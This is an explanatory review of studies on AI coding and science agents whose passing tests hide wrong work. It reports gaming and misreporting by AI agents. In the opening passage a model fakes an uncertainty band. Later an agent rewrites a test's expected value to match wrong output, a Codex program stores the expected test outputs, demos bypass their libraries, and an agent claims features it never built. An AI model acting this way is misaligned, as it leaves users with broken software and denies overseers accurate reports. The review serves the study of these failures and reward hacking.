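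Schwartz had asked for an uncertainty band on the plot of the final prediction, calculated by a standard method that combines three sources of uncertainty. The model dropped one source because it judged the variation too large, then adjusted the curve to make it look smoother. Readers would have used the band to decide how far to trust the prediction.

The most serious error was in the formula on which the rest of the paper depended, which the model had copied from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz also missed the error at first and needed hours to confirm that it was the problem. The model then fixed it after a single instruction to derive the faulty part from first principles, much as a short hint about damping had been enough in CLAX-PT. The corrected final plot looks similar to the one the model had faked, so a reader could not have told from the plots alone which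 was right.

Schwartz's account is weaker evidence than Nguyen's about tuned constants in particular. He doesn't list the parameters the model adjusted, how far it moved them or how often, and the model had no fixed test suite to pass. The agreement he describes was mostly between curves on a plot. He saw the adjustments themselves in the work, but he is guessing about motive when he writes that the model faked results and hoped he wouldn't notice.

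### Correct answers with the wrong explanation

An agent can make a similar mistake without tuning any constant if its explanation of a result holds only under the conditions it examined. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, studied this pattern in 28 runs of a simulated physics experiment and called it "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism".

The simulation, built with Geant4, a standard particle physics toolkit, sends either an electron or a muon (a heavier relative of the electron) through ice past a single light detector. Each agent had to find out whether the light's arrival times reveal which particle passed. It could run the simulation six times, with 50 particles per run, at distances between 10 and 25 metres.

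One good measure is the share of photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first. A muon travels in a straight line and emits light at a fixed angle, so the light that reaches the detector directly comes from one short stretch of its path and arrives almost together. An electron sets off a shower of particles whose light arrives over roughly ten nanoseconds. At 10 metres, the share is 37% for muons and 17% for electrons.

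Eulig ran 20 episodes with Claude Opus 4.6, five under each of four sets of instructions, and eight with two older Google models. An episode counted as a case of the pattern if the result held up on the agent's own data under the conditions it cited, but the explanation contradicted that data or claimed more than the data supported.

| Instructions | Cases with Claude Opus 4.6 | Cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro |
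|---|---|---|
| Open question | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Open question with a five-step procedure | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Formula for the good measure supplied | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Partly false background information | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |

The total is four of 20 for Claude and three of eight for the Gemini models. The abstract of *Position* on the conference website gives four of eight for Gemini. The extra episode is probably one that the full paper classes as an ordinary failure, because the separation the agent claimed at 10 metres was close to chance when Eulig recalculated it.

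The three Claude cases under the open question are the most similar to the pendulum case. Each agent noticed that early light mattered, but measured the share of photons in the first 20–25% of the event's own time range instead of in a fixed one-nanosecond window. At 10 metres this share was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons, so the agents concluded that electron light has the sharper leading edge. The fixed window shows the opposite. The agents were largely measuring the number of photons, which was typically 114 for an electron event and 14 for a muon event. With so many photons in an electron event, a few late ones stretch the time range, so most of the light falls in its first quarter. At 25 metres, where both particles yield about four photons, the two shares were equal at 51%.

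These agents had varied the distance. They saw the separation fade and limited their claims to short range, but they kept the wrong explanation. The data that would have corrected it were already on disk, and none of the three calculated the share for a fixed window. (In all three reports this measure was secondary to another one, such as the number of photons, so the main result did not depend on it.)

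In another episode, the background information contained the false claim that electrons should produce more early light. All five Claude agents in this group rejected the claim because their data contradicted it. One of them then chose the spread of arrival times as its best measure, reasoning that the geometry of a muon's track produces a spread of 10–15 nanoseconds. In its own table, the spread at 10 metres was nearly the same for muons (6.73 nanoseconds) and electrons (6.52). The measure did separate the particles at 20 and 25 metres, and the agent's result held up there.

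All five Claude agents that received the formula used it correctly and noted that it became unreliable at 25 metres, where there were too few photons. None of the five given only the open question found the formula. The five-step procedure, which required agents to challenge their own conclusions, produced no Claude cases, but four of the five agents could not have given a wrong physical explanation because they gave none for their final choice. They had given up on timing and used the number of photons or a statistical classifier instead.

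Eulig proposes using an agent's explanation to make a prediction for a distance that the agent did not use as support, then comparing that prediction with the simulation. This flagged four of the seven cases. Flagging the other three required recalculating the fixed-window measure, which is possible only when someone already knows the right measure. Eulig devised both checks after classifying the episodes, so flagging all seven is weak evidence of how well the checks would work on new ones.

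Noise also affects the check. One Gemini agent claimed that muons have the wider spread of arrival times, and the check flagged the claim because its own run at 25 metres gave the reverse. When Eulig pooled the runs, muons had the wider spread at 25 metres, so the run that triggered the flag was a fluctuation. The claim still fails as a general rule because the pooled spreads are about equal at 10 metres.

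Eulig classified all the episodes alone and claims only that the pattern exists, not how common it is. Unlike in CLAX-PT, the agents in this study had no expected values to match. They chose what to measure and then explained it, so pressure to make a test pass cannot have caused the errors.

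## Tests that the agent writes for itself

When nobody supplies tests, a coding agent usually writes its own and works out the expected values itself. As Sion and April point out, an agent that has misread the task repeats the mistake in its tests.

Suppose the task asks for a function f, but the agent takes it to mean q. The agent writes a program that computes q, then writes tests whose expected values are q(x₁), …, q(xₙ). The program passes all the tests, however many there are and however tight the tolerance. A program that computes f would pass only if f and q agree on every test input.

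For example, an agent might take the period of a pendulum to be the time of one swing from side to side, when it is the time to swing there and back. Its program will then compute π√(L/g), which is 1.003 seconds for a one-metre pendulum on Earth. If the agent calculates the expected values the same way, the program will pass tests at twenty lengths and on three planets. A Moon test with the correct expected value caught the program that left out gravity. The agent's version of that test would fail a correct program, because its expected value is 2.47 seconds instead of 4.94.

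### How an error in the code reaches the tests

An agent can also understand the task, write faulty code, and then write tests that match what that code does. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how much seeing faulty code weakens a model's tests. The researchers had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write ten programs for each of many short Python tasks. For each task, they kept the faulty program that failed the fewest of the benchmark's own tests. They then asked for new tests, and counted a fault as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

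Tests that the model wrote from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests it wrote after the faulty code. Showing the model the description as well as the code raised detection by only 1.9 percentage points over the code alone. Removing the code raised it by another 13.2 points. Asking the model to reason first, or to check its tests afterwards, did not eliminate the difference.

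The weaker tests, written in the same session as the program, executed 95–99% of its lines, about as many as tests written from the description. They were often more likely to use an input on which the faulty and correct programs behave differently. The models therefore probably found inputs that could reveal the fault but wrote the wrong expected values for them, although Konstantinou and colleagues did not check those values directly.

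The researchers deliberately chose faults that were hard to find, so neither 14% nor 25% is a general detection rate. Even without seeing the code, the models missed about three quarters of these faults. A model can also misread the same description again in a fresh session. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) describes such mistakes in a sample of 100 invalid tests written by models. Of these tests, 28% expected behaviour that the specification had not requested, and 15% came from misunderstanding what the function should do.

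### Seventeen finite-element tasks

The finite element method is a standard way to calculate how structures bend, vibrate or break. It divides an object into small pieces, called elements, approximates the movement of each with a simple formula, and solves for all of them together. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) set 17 finite element programming tasks, each with a detailed specification. The tasks included calculating how a thin plate bends and how a three-dimensional block vibrates. A program counted as correct only if its output matched that of a reference implementation on every input in a fixed set.

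Fifteen models attempted each task five times, each time in a single response and without running any code. Six of them also worked as agents in two set-ups, again with five attempts per task. SimpleAgent, which the researchers built for the study, let the model run Python code and submit a program, and instructed it to write tests and fix any failures. OpenHands, an open-source framework, also let the model edit files, use the command line and browse the web.

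The table shows the share of attempts that produced a correct program.

| Model | Single response | SimpleAgent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 85.9% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.2% | 75.3% | 82.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.4% | 72.9% | 52.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 57.6% | 60.0% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 57.6% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9% | 65.9% | 44.7% |
| All six | 59.0% | 69.6% | 63.1% |

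Running and revising code helped overall, but for most models the gain was modest. OpenHands did worse partly because 85 of its 510 runs ended without a submission, nearly always because the agent had used up its budget. Across both set-ups, the agents submitted 926 programs, of which 249 (27%) were wrong. The agent had done at least some testing in all 249 cases.

Results also varied between attempts. With SimpleAgent, Claude Opus 5 had an estimated 96.5% chance of getting at least one of three attempts right, but only a 77.1% chance of getting all three right. If all three programs pass the tests the agent wrote for them, a user can't tell from those tests which ones are wrong.

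### Six types of self-testing failure

Hamdi and colleagues sorted the 249 wrong submissions into six types. One submission can belong to several types, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Type of failure | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The tests covered too few conditions | 182 | 73.1% |
| The agent relied on general consistency checks | 175 | 70.3% |
| The code and the tests shared an error | 71 | 28.5% |
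| The agent adjusted a test, or its reading of the result, to fit the output | 30 | 12.0% |
| The agent changed the code after its last test | 15 | 6.0% |
| The tests were too loose to detect real errors | 11 | 4.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests for the vibrating block are an example of narrow coverage. They used only a cube with edges of length 1, aligned with the coordinate axes. The program passed them but failed the benchmark's test on a distorted mesh, where the elements are not neat cubes.

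GLM-5.2 failed the same distorted-mesh test after relying on general checks. It confirmed that the stiffness matrix, which relates forces to displacements, was symmetric. It also checked the block's response to rigid-body motion and one property of the unit cube's geometry. Every correct program passes these checks, but many incorrect ones do too.

Hamdi and colleagues do not identify the actual error in either program, but a hypothetical mistake shows how this can happen. Finite-element programs usually calculate on a standard cube and use a 3-by-3 matrix, the Jacobian J, to convert the results to each real element. For the unit cube, J is normally half the identity matrix, so a program that swaps the rows and columns of J gives the same results there, but it gives wrong strains on a skewed element.

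| Check | On a unit cube | On a skewed element |
|---|---|---|
| The stiffness matrix is symmetric | Missed | Missed |
| The determinant of J gives the right volume | Missed | Missed |
| Shifting the block without turning it produces no force | Missed | Missed |
| Turning the block slightly produces no force | Missed | Detected |
| The displacement under a load matches an independent value | Missed | Detected |

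The symmetry check misses the mistake because the program builds the stiffness matrix from products of the form BᵀDB, where B converts displacements to strains and D describes the material. If D is symmetric, the product is symmetric even when B is wrong. Transposing a matrix also leaves its determinant unchanged. Of the 249 wrong submissions, 137 had both narrow coverage and an over-reliance on general checks.

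The clearest case of an error shared by a program and its tests came from Kimi K3, which had to calculate the stress in a metal that hardens as it deforms permanently. It misinterpreted a material parameter and used the same interpretation to calculate the expected values for its tests. The tests passed, but the program failed four of the benchmark's five checks.

Hamdi and colleagues do not name the parameter, but the hardening rate is easy to misread. It can mean the slope of stress against either permanent strain or total strain. For a metal with a stiffness of 200 gigapascals, a slope of 20 gigapascals against permanent strain is 18.2 against total strain. Using 20 as the slope against total strain would make the calculated hardening 10% too strong, and any expected value based on the same mistake would be wrong by the same amount. Kimi K3 solved this task in 10 of its 15 attempts across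 the three set-ups, so an independent second attempt might have exposed the mistake.

In a related task, Kimi K3 wrote a test with the correct expected stress, and its program failed the test. Instead of fixing the program, the agent replaced the expected value with a calculation that matched the wrong output. The program passed the revised test but failed three of the benchmark's five checks.

If a user had supplied the test, replacing its expected value would have been tampering. But a test the agent wrote itself may be wrong, in which case the agent should correct it. A reviewer who sees only that an expected value changed has to work out the answer independently to tell whether the change was a correction.

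The examples of the two rarest types both come from runs of GPT-5.6 Luna. In one run, Luna changed a formula after its tests had passed and submitted the new version untested. The program then reported a negative accumulated permanent strain, although this quantity starts at zero and can only increase. Fourteen of the 15 cases of this type came from SimpleAgent, which accepted a submission if the last code the agent ran had finished without an error, even if the agent had since changed the program. In the other run, Luna set an absolute tolerance larger than the expected displacement, so a program that returned zero would have passed. The submitted program failed all six benchmark checks.

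### How reliable the failure percentages are

Three language models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, labelled every case and agreed on the full set of labels in 104 of them. GPT-6 Astra alone decided the other 145, which were 58% of the cases. It tended to add labels. The initial judges assigned narrow coverage in 68.1% of their verdicts, compared with 73.1% in the final classification, and the other five types also became more common.

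The researchers read more than 20 of the agents' records to develop the categories, but do not report checking the final labels against human labels. The initial judges agreed least about loose tests, narrow coverage and general checks, so the two largest percentages are among the least certain.

Hindsight may have inflated the figure for narrow coverage. The judges saw the reference implementation and the inputs on which each program had failed, so they could easily conclude that the agent should have tested those inputs.

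The percentages also describe only wrong submissions. Nobody labelled the 677 correct ones, whose tests may have been just as narrow. If they were, narrow coverage would not help predict which programs are wrong. The 73.1% is therefore not the probability that a narrowly tested program is wrong, and the 28.5% is not the share of all submissions in which agents repeat an error in their tests.

### Test-writing as a separate skill

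Hamdi and colleagues also measured how well all 15 models write tests when that is the whole task. Each model received a specification and a description of the tests required, and wrote the tests in a single response. A test succeeded only if it accepted the reference implementation and rejected every faulty program assigned to it, so a test that accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero. Each attempt's score is the fraction of its tests that succeed.

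| Model | Successful tests | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.6% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.5% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.3% | 54.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.6% | 78.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.9% | 87.1% |

Claude Fable 5.1 was the best programmer of the 15 models, but only about half its tests succeeded. GPT-6 Astra was slightly worse at programming and the best at writing tests. (In a small trial that split the work between these two models, one writing code and the other testing it, the results were more consistent than in any other set-up.)

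Astra's nearly equal scores do not show that it is equally good at both tasks. A program gets credit only if it matches the reference on every input, while a set of tests can receive partial credit. The test score also depends on which faulty programs the researchers chose, since subtle faults are harder to reject than crude ones. Rankings within each column are meaningful, but differences between the columns are not.

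A model's score for its tests can differ widely from its score for its programs on the same task. In 75 attempts at a task involving the formulas for a triangular plate element, the models wrote only four correct programs, yet seven models got a perfect score for their tests. On the easiest version of the plate-bending task, 73 of 75 programs were correct, but nine models, including Fable, wrote no successful tests. Fable's tests also scored 0% on one version of the vibrating-block task and 100% on another, probably because the two versions required different tests.

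A high test-writing score doesn't guarantee that a model will test its own work well. GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third of the 15 models at writing tests, but as an agent it produced 68 of the 249 wrong submissions, more than any other model. The judges found narrow coverage in 59 of them. The researchers specified what to test in the test-writing task, but Luna had to choose what to test when it worked as an agent.

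### What agents' tests check

Some tests written by agents contain no expected value. A test normally includes an assertion, a statement that makes the test fail if some condition is false. Without an assertion, the test usually passes as long as the program doesn't crash.

*All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) classified 86,156 sets of changes to test files by the strength of their assertions. The changes came from 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) written by five coding agents. An assertion counted as strong if, for example, it compared a result with an expected value or checked for a particular error, and as weak if it only checked that a result existed. Assertions were weak or absent in 80.2% of these sets.

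This figure probably understates the quality of the tests. The classification covered only the lines an agent had added, so a small edit to a file full of good assertions could count as having none. Among new files, which avoid this problem, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The data end in July 2025, so they are weak evidence about current agents.

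Banik and colleagues acknowledge that an assertion their method classes as strong can still be wrong, because the method detects a comparison but can't check whether the expected value is right. Kimi K3's tests with the misread material parameter would probably have counted as strong.

Agents also write temporary tests while they work. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined these tests in attempts to fix 500 real software issues. In the test files of all five models compared, statements that print a value outnumbered assertions. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 such print statements and five assertions per solved issue. When a test only prints a number, the agent has to act as the test oracle and judge whether the number looks right.

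Writing more tests did not clearly help the agents solve more issues. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to write new test files, it solved 359 issues, as many as before. Two other models solved 13 and 9 fewer issues when asked not to write any. Neither drop was statistically significant, but the data don't rule out a real loss of several percentage points.

### Self-tests compared with hidden tests

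*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of how well a passing self-test indicates correct code. Its benchmark, FeatureArc, has 73 software features from real projects, each divided into two to ten stages. An agent receives the specification for one stage at a time and builds on its own earlier code. Hidden tests check the new behaviour after every stage, but the agent never learns the results.

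Ten agents worked through all 263 stages and ended 73.8% of them with a passing self-test. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages, so a passing self-test was only weak evidence that a stage would pass the hidden tests.

| Stages | Share of all that passed the hidden tests | Share of those ending on a passing self-test |
|---|---|---|
| All stages | 50.4% | 52.7% |
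| Stages after a successful one | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| Stages after a failed one | 22.6% | 24.5% |

The outcome of the previous stage predicted whether a stage would pass much better than the agents' own tests did. After a failed stage, agents usually built on the faulty code, and in 94.9% of such cases they never noticed the earlier error. Agents passed 62.7% of first stages, but only 28.5% of the finished features worked as a whole.

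Comparing stages that ended on a passing self-test with all stages slightly understates the value of a passing self-test, because those stages make up about three quarters of the total. Stages that ended on a failing self-test passed the hidden tests 45.2% of the time, 7.5 percentage points less often than those that ended on a passing one. When Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage, the gap was 5 points.

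Failing self-tests were a poor guide partly because some of the failures had nothing to do with the agent's work. Agents said this was the reason in 321 of the 367 stages that ended on a failing test, but they had checked this by running the same test on the original code in only 23 of those cases.

Language models also did the labelling in this study, and one of them, Tencent's Hunyuan 4 Preview, was among the ten agents. However, a researcher who labelled 180 stages without seeing the models' answers agreed with them on the last test result in 91% of cases. The last test an agent ran may have already existed in the project, so the figures are not limited to tests that agents wrote. The features were ordinary software, and the rates could differ for scientific code.

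An agent's own tests can hardly detect some failures. In 18% of the failed stages, the hidden tests did not compile with the agent's code, most often because a function was missing or its inputs had the wrong type. If an agent gives a function the wrong name, its own tests will use that name too and pass. The specification for the current stage contained 44% of the missing names.

Testing every requirement helped, but the agent still often failed the hidden tests. When its own tests covered all the acceptance criteria, 54.9% of stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 42.1% when they covered only some. In 239 stages that did not directly follow a failed stage, the agent covered every criterion and passed its own tests but failed the hidden ones. The most common cause, in 54% of these stages, was wrong logic or a misread specification. The hidden tests were reasonable. In a sample of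 60 such stages, the specifications stated the first expectation that the program failed in 34 cases and implied it in 12, and in the other 14 it followed from the project's existing code.

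## Passing tests without delivering the requested software

Tests written by someone other than the agent do not repeat the agent's misreading of the task, but they can still omit part of what the user asked for. An agent can then pass every test without cheating and still deliver the wrong product.

### A working demo and an unused library

Microsoft researchers Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) studied this in *Building to the Test*, using a task with an unusually clear specification. Agents had to rebuild the table component of Fluent UI, Microsoft's library of interface parts. Users can sort and select the table's rows, resize its columns and move around it with the arrow keys. The original uses the web framework React, and the agents had to rebuild it in another, Angular. They could look up any behaviour in the original code. The instructions asked for a library of reusable parts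 that other programmers could build into their own applications, and ruled out a single demonstration program.

The researchers had 222 tests that operate a web page in a browser and check how it responds. A library has no page of its own, so the tests need a demo, a small application that displays the library's parts. The original component passes all 222. Agents with access to the tests could run them as often as they liked, but saw only each test's name and whether it passed.

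Both agents used GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and the other with GPT-5.5. Each did the task three times under each of three sets of instructions, for 18 runs in total. The table shows how many tests passed in each run, and in how many runs the demo bypassed the library by doing part of the library's work itself.

| Instructions | Claude: tests passed | Claude: library bypassed | GPT-5.5: tests passed | GPT-5.5: library bypassed |
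|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the tests | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 3 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Tests available, with a warning not to treat them as the goal | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 3 |
| Tests available, no warning | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 |

Without the tests, the agents delivered real libraries that lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours. With the tests, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222, but in seven of them the demo used its own code for jobs such as sorting rows or resizing columns.

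Ma and colleagues examined four functions in each of seven runs: selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation. The demo bypassed the library in 20 of the 28 cases. In 12 of those, the library contained code for the function but the demo never called it. In the other eight, the library had no such code or only the visible part, such as a handle for resizing a column but no code to change its width. One GPT-5.5 run produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, yet the agent's closing message listed sorting, selection and resizing among the features it had implemented.

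These demos behave correctly in nearly every way the tests check. But the tests don't check which code produces that behavior, so a programmer who installs one of these libraries may get code that no test has run. A scientific library could have a similar problem if all its tests run through one example script.

### Disabling the library's code

The researchers identified the unused code by reading the programs, then confirmed by experiment that it was unused. They replaced the library's code for one function with code that does nothing and re-ran that function's tests. If the demo relies on the library, some of these tests should fail.

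A Claude run and a GPT-5.5 run both had perfect scores on column resizing. After the change, the demo from the Claude run passed 17 of the 29 resizing tests, while the demo from the GPT-5.5 run still passed all 29. Disabling any of the 12 unused functions made no difference to the results. As a control, the researchers also disabled three functions that the demos did appear to use, and tests failed each time.

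This shows that the library code was unused, but not whether it works. Testing that would require connecting it to a demo. The researchers did this for the six runs without tests, which had produced no demo that the tests could use. In one case, they repeated the agents' mistake by writing a demo that supplied keyboard navigation the library lacked. This raised the score from 148 to 170 until they noticed and removed the navigation.

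### How the two agents differed

GPT-5.5 bypassed the library in all five runs in which it used the tests, with or without the warning. In the sixth run, it opened the test tool's help text but never ran the tests. After about nine minutes, it delivered a library that passes 161 of them.

Claude bypassed the library in two of the three runs where the instructions contained no warning, and in none of the runs where they did. With so few runs, this difference could be chance. The instructions without the warning also differed in other ways, such as telling the agent to read the names of failing tests, fix the corresponding part and run the tests again.

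Even in runs where the demo used the library, Claude neglected work that the tests did not check. Without access to the tests, it wrote 10 or 11 files of its own unit tests per run and the file that Angular needs to publish a library, but it wrote neither in its six runs with access. It also worked for 65 to 221 minutes in those six runs, compared with 17 to 27 minutes without access, so the higher scores partly reflect extra effort.

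Keyboard navigation was the exception. In 10 of the 11 runs that produced a demo, the demo used the library for it. The task asked for navigation as directives, which a page can use by adding an attribute to its markup, but for sorting and selection as services, which a page has to call from its own code. Ma and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain the pattern, but they did not test it. They also leave open how common the failure is, since they studied only one task and two agents.

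### Features that fail in combination

Software can also pass a test for each feature but fail when a user combines features. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents write such software. Its 30 tasks range in size from a parser for JSON, a simple data format, with a reference implementation of 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel of 110,000 lines.

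Each task comes with a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. The agent can run these while it works. The researchers then run held-out tests that combine the features. The specification requires these combinations, and the reference implementation passes both sets of tests. Zhao and colleagues subtract one pass rate from the other:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed.

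For a database, the visible tests check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, but a held-out test might do both in one query. Agents often wrote independent code for each feature, and the grouping code then couldn't find columns from the joined table. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones.

The table compares it with three C compilers, or programs that passed for one.

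| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database with separate code for each feature | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| "Compiler" that stored expected outputs | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Real compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Compiler by Carlini's agents | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

For the program in the second row, the Codex agent had stored the expected outputs of the visible tests. The program returned the matching output instead of compiling anything. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines. The search software managing the run kept whichever version scored highest on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler.

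A small gap does not mean a program is good, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero. Some of the agents' compilers had no gap because they did not work at all.

Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference implementation. (The abstract gives 28 points without specifying that the figure describes the worst runs.) The worst gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines. The trend accounts for only about a fifth of the variation.

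Zhao and colleagues explain the trend by noting that the number of ways features can interact grows much faster than the number of tests. The average number of visible tests barely changes, from 53 for the smallest tasks to 54 for the largest, while the reference code grows from 5,100 lines to 45,600. The smallest tasks therefore have one visible test per 96 lines and the largest have one per 844, so part of the trend may come from having fewer tests per line of code.

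Adding visible tests of feature combinations had mixed results. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler task. The researchers think extra tests help when an agent is able to build the right software but lacks information, and can widen the gap when the combinations are too difficult for it. Nearly all models in the study did well on the visible tests, but stronger models did better on the held-out ones. The main agents ran GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models may have smaller gaps.

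A test suite can also omit a whole category of input. Most of the held-out tests that Carlini's compiler failed used invalid C programs, which a compiler should reject. It accepted, for example, a function call with too many arguments and two variables with the same name in the same scope. Zhao and colleagues attribute these failures to the GCC project tests that guided the compiler's development, which check only that valid programs run correctly. Carlini's other major test, building the Linux kernel, doesn't involve invalid code either.

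The compiler's score of 83.3% probably overstates its ability. Of the 299 held-out tests, 150 come from the same GCC suite, which Zhao and colleagues say the compiler had already passed in full. If it passed all 150 again, it scored about 66% on the remaining 149.

### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

The maintainers of a software project, who decide which changes to accept, look at more than test results. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares their judgement with the results of an automatic grader. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, took patches (proposed code changes) that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark has 500 real software issues and grades each patch by running tests.

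Four maintainers from three Python projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, without being told whether a person or a model had written them. Of these, 265 had passed the tests (the sum of METR's counts for the five models). The maintainers reviewed the other 31, which had failed, to check whether the tests were rejecting good work. They found a valid patch for only one of the 27 issues that the failed patches tried to fix.

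Maintainers are not perfectly consistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They would have merged only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' benchmark scores were 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates.

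The adjustment is uncertain because the 68% is based on only 47 human patches, giving it a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. METR does not include this margin in its calculations.

A rejected patch did not necessarily do the wrong thing. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, and METR distinguishes three:

- The patch does not fix the issue or contains a bug.
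- The patch breaks other code.
- The code is poorly written, for example because it is long-winded or ignores the project's conventions.

Only the first two concern what the software does. METR charts their shares without giving the numbers, so the study gives no precise rate of functional errors among patches that passed the tests. The mix also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests and failed to fix the issue. With Claude Opus 4, more of the problems concerned only code quality. METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025), which studied one model, also separated functional errors from missing tests, poor documentation and formatting.

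The agents had one attempt and could not respond to review comments, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it expects that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems.

The models are also old, dating from mid-2024 to September 2025 for the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Joel Becker, a co-author, expects AI progress to close even two- to tenfold gaps quickly. The study is good evidence that passing these tests was not the same as satisfying a maintainer in 2025, but not of how large the difference is now.

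### Repairs to scientific software

*SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 119 tasks from 98 scientific software projects in 20 fields. In each task, an agent must repair or extend existing code and can run a set of visible tests. The researchers then run hidden tests, which may use other parameter values, boundary conditions or orderings of the data.

Some tasks involve errors in units and normalisation. In one chemistry program, a density threshold stays in its old unit when the grid switches to a new one. In a materials program, the agent has to convert stress into a virial, a measure of internal forces with the dimension of energy. Stress is energy per volume, so the conversion involves the volume of the simulated material. In a third task, the strength of random noise on a grid depends on the volume of each grid cell. A test on cells of volume 1 would not reveal a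 misplaced volume factor.

The best of the eight agents was Claude Code running Claude Opus 5. It scored 96.64% on the visible tests but passed every hidden test on only 57 of 119 tasks (47.90%). The second standard is much stricter, since one failed test fails the whole task. On average, its patches passed 75% of the hidden tests.

All the visible scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 119, which suggests that each task's visible tests pass or fail together. If so, Opus 5 passed the visible tests in 115 tasks, and at least 58 of those patches failed a hidden test.

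Xu and colleagues assigned one main cause to each unsuccessful attempt. The table combines the results for all eight agents and also shows Opus 5 separately. It leaves out four Opus 5 attempts that failed for technical reasons.

| Cause of failure | All eight agents | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The repair was incomplete or did not fit the rest of the software | 211 (33%) | 21 |
| The agent used a wrong or incomplete scientific concept | 177 (28%) | 24 |
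| The repair did not extend to cases the agent had not seen | 153 (24%) | 11 |
| The agent fixed the symptom without finding the cause | 98 (15%) | 2 |

Gaps in scientific knowledge were the most common cause for Opus 5 and Nex N2, but incomplete repairs were more common overall. That lead depends heavily on DeepSeek V4 Flash, which accounts for 48 of the 211 incomplete repairs. Without it, the two causes are almost equal, with 163 incomplete repairs and 154 knowledge gaps. They are also hard to separate, because an agent that doesn't understand a physical principle may repair one module and overlook another where the same principle applies.

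To test whether missing knowledge was the main obstacle, Xu and colleagues gave two models the same code for 91 tasks, with and without scientific background such as equations, excerpts from papers and expert advice. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved more tasks with the background (21 versus 15), but GPT-5.6 Sol solved fewer (29 versus 33).

Neither difference is conclusive. DeepSeek solved nine tasks only with the background and three only without it, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 15% of the time. After reading GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, the researchers suggest that background material can rule out wrong solutions but can also lead an agent to accept a supplied explanation too early. The two-word hint that rescued CLAX-PT therefore looks less typical. Nguyen gave that hint after seeing where the agent was stuck, while these models received general material at the start.

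### Whether this is reward hacking

The term "reward hacking" comes from reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trying to increase a numerical reward. It usually means raising the reward without achieving what the system's designers wanted. Researchers disagree about whether it covers agents that genuinely pass the tests but deliver the wrong software.

Zhao and colleagues use it for any positive gap between the visible and held-out results. Ma and colleagues reject it for the bypassed libraries. They argue that their tests were honest because a correct program passes them, the agents could not read their code, and the instructions never made passing them the goal. (The instructions without the warning came close, since they told the agent to stop once the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.)

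Under the definition Zhao and colleagues use, an agent is reward hacking if optimising the test score takes it away from the user's real objective, even if the tests are not faulty. A correct program also passes SpecBench's visible tests, but a perfect score for a demo with no working library behind it is still a clear case of reward hacking.

The gap in SpecBench is a poor measure of it, however. It counts any program that handles single features better than combinations, even when the cause is an ordinary programming mistake. Zhao and colleagues write that the agents behind the faulty databases were not deliberately hacking. The measure would also miss the bypassed libraries, because the demo works and would probably pass held-out tests of the same demo too, leaving the gap close to zero.

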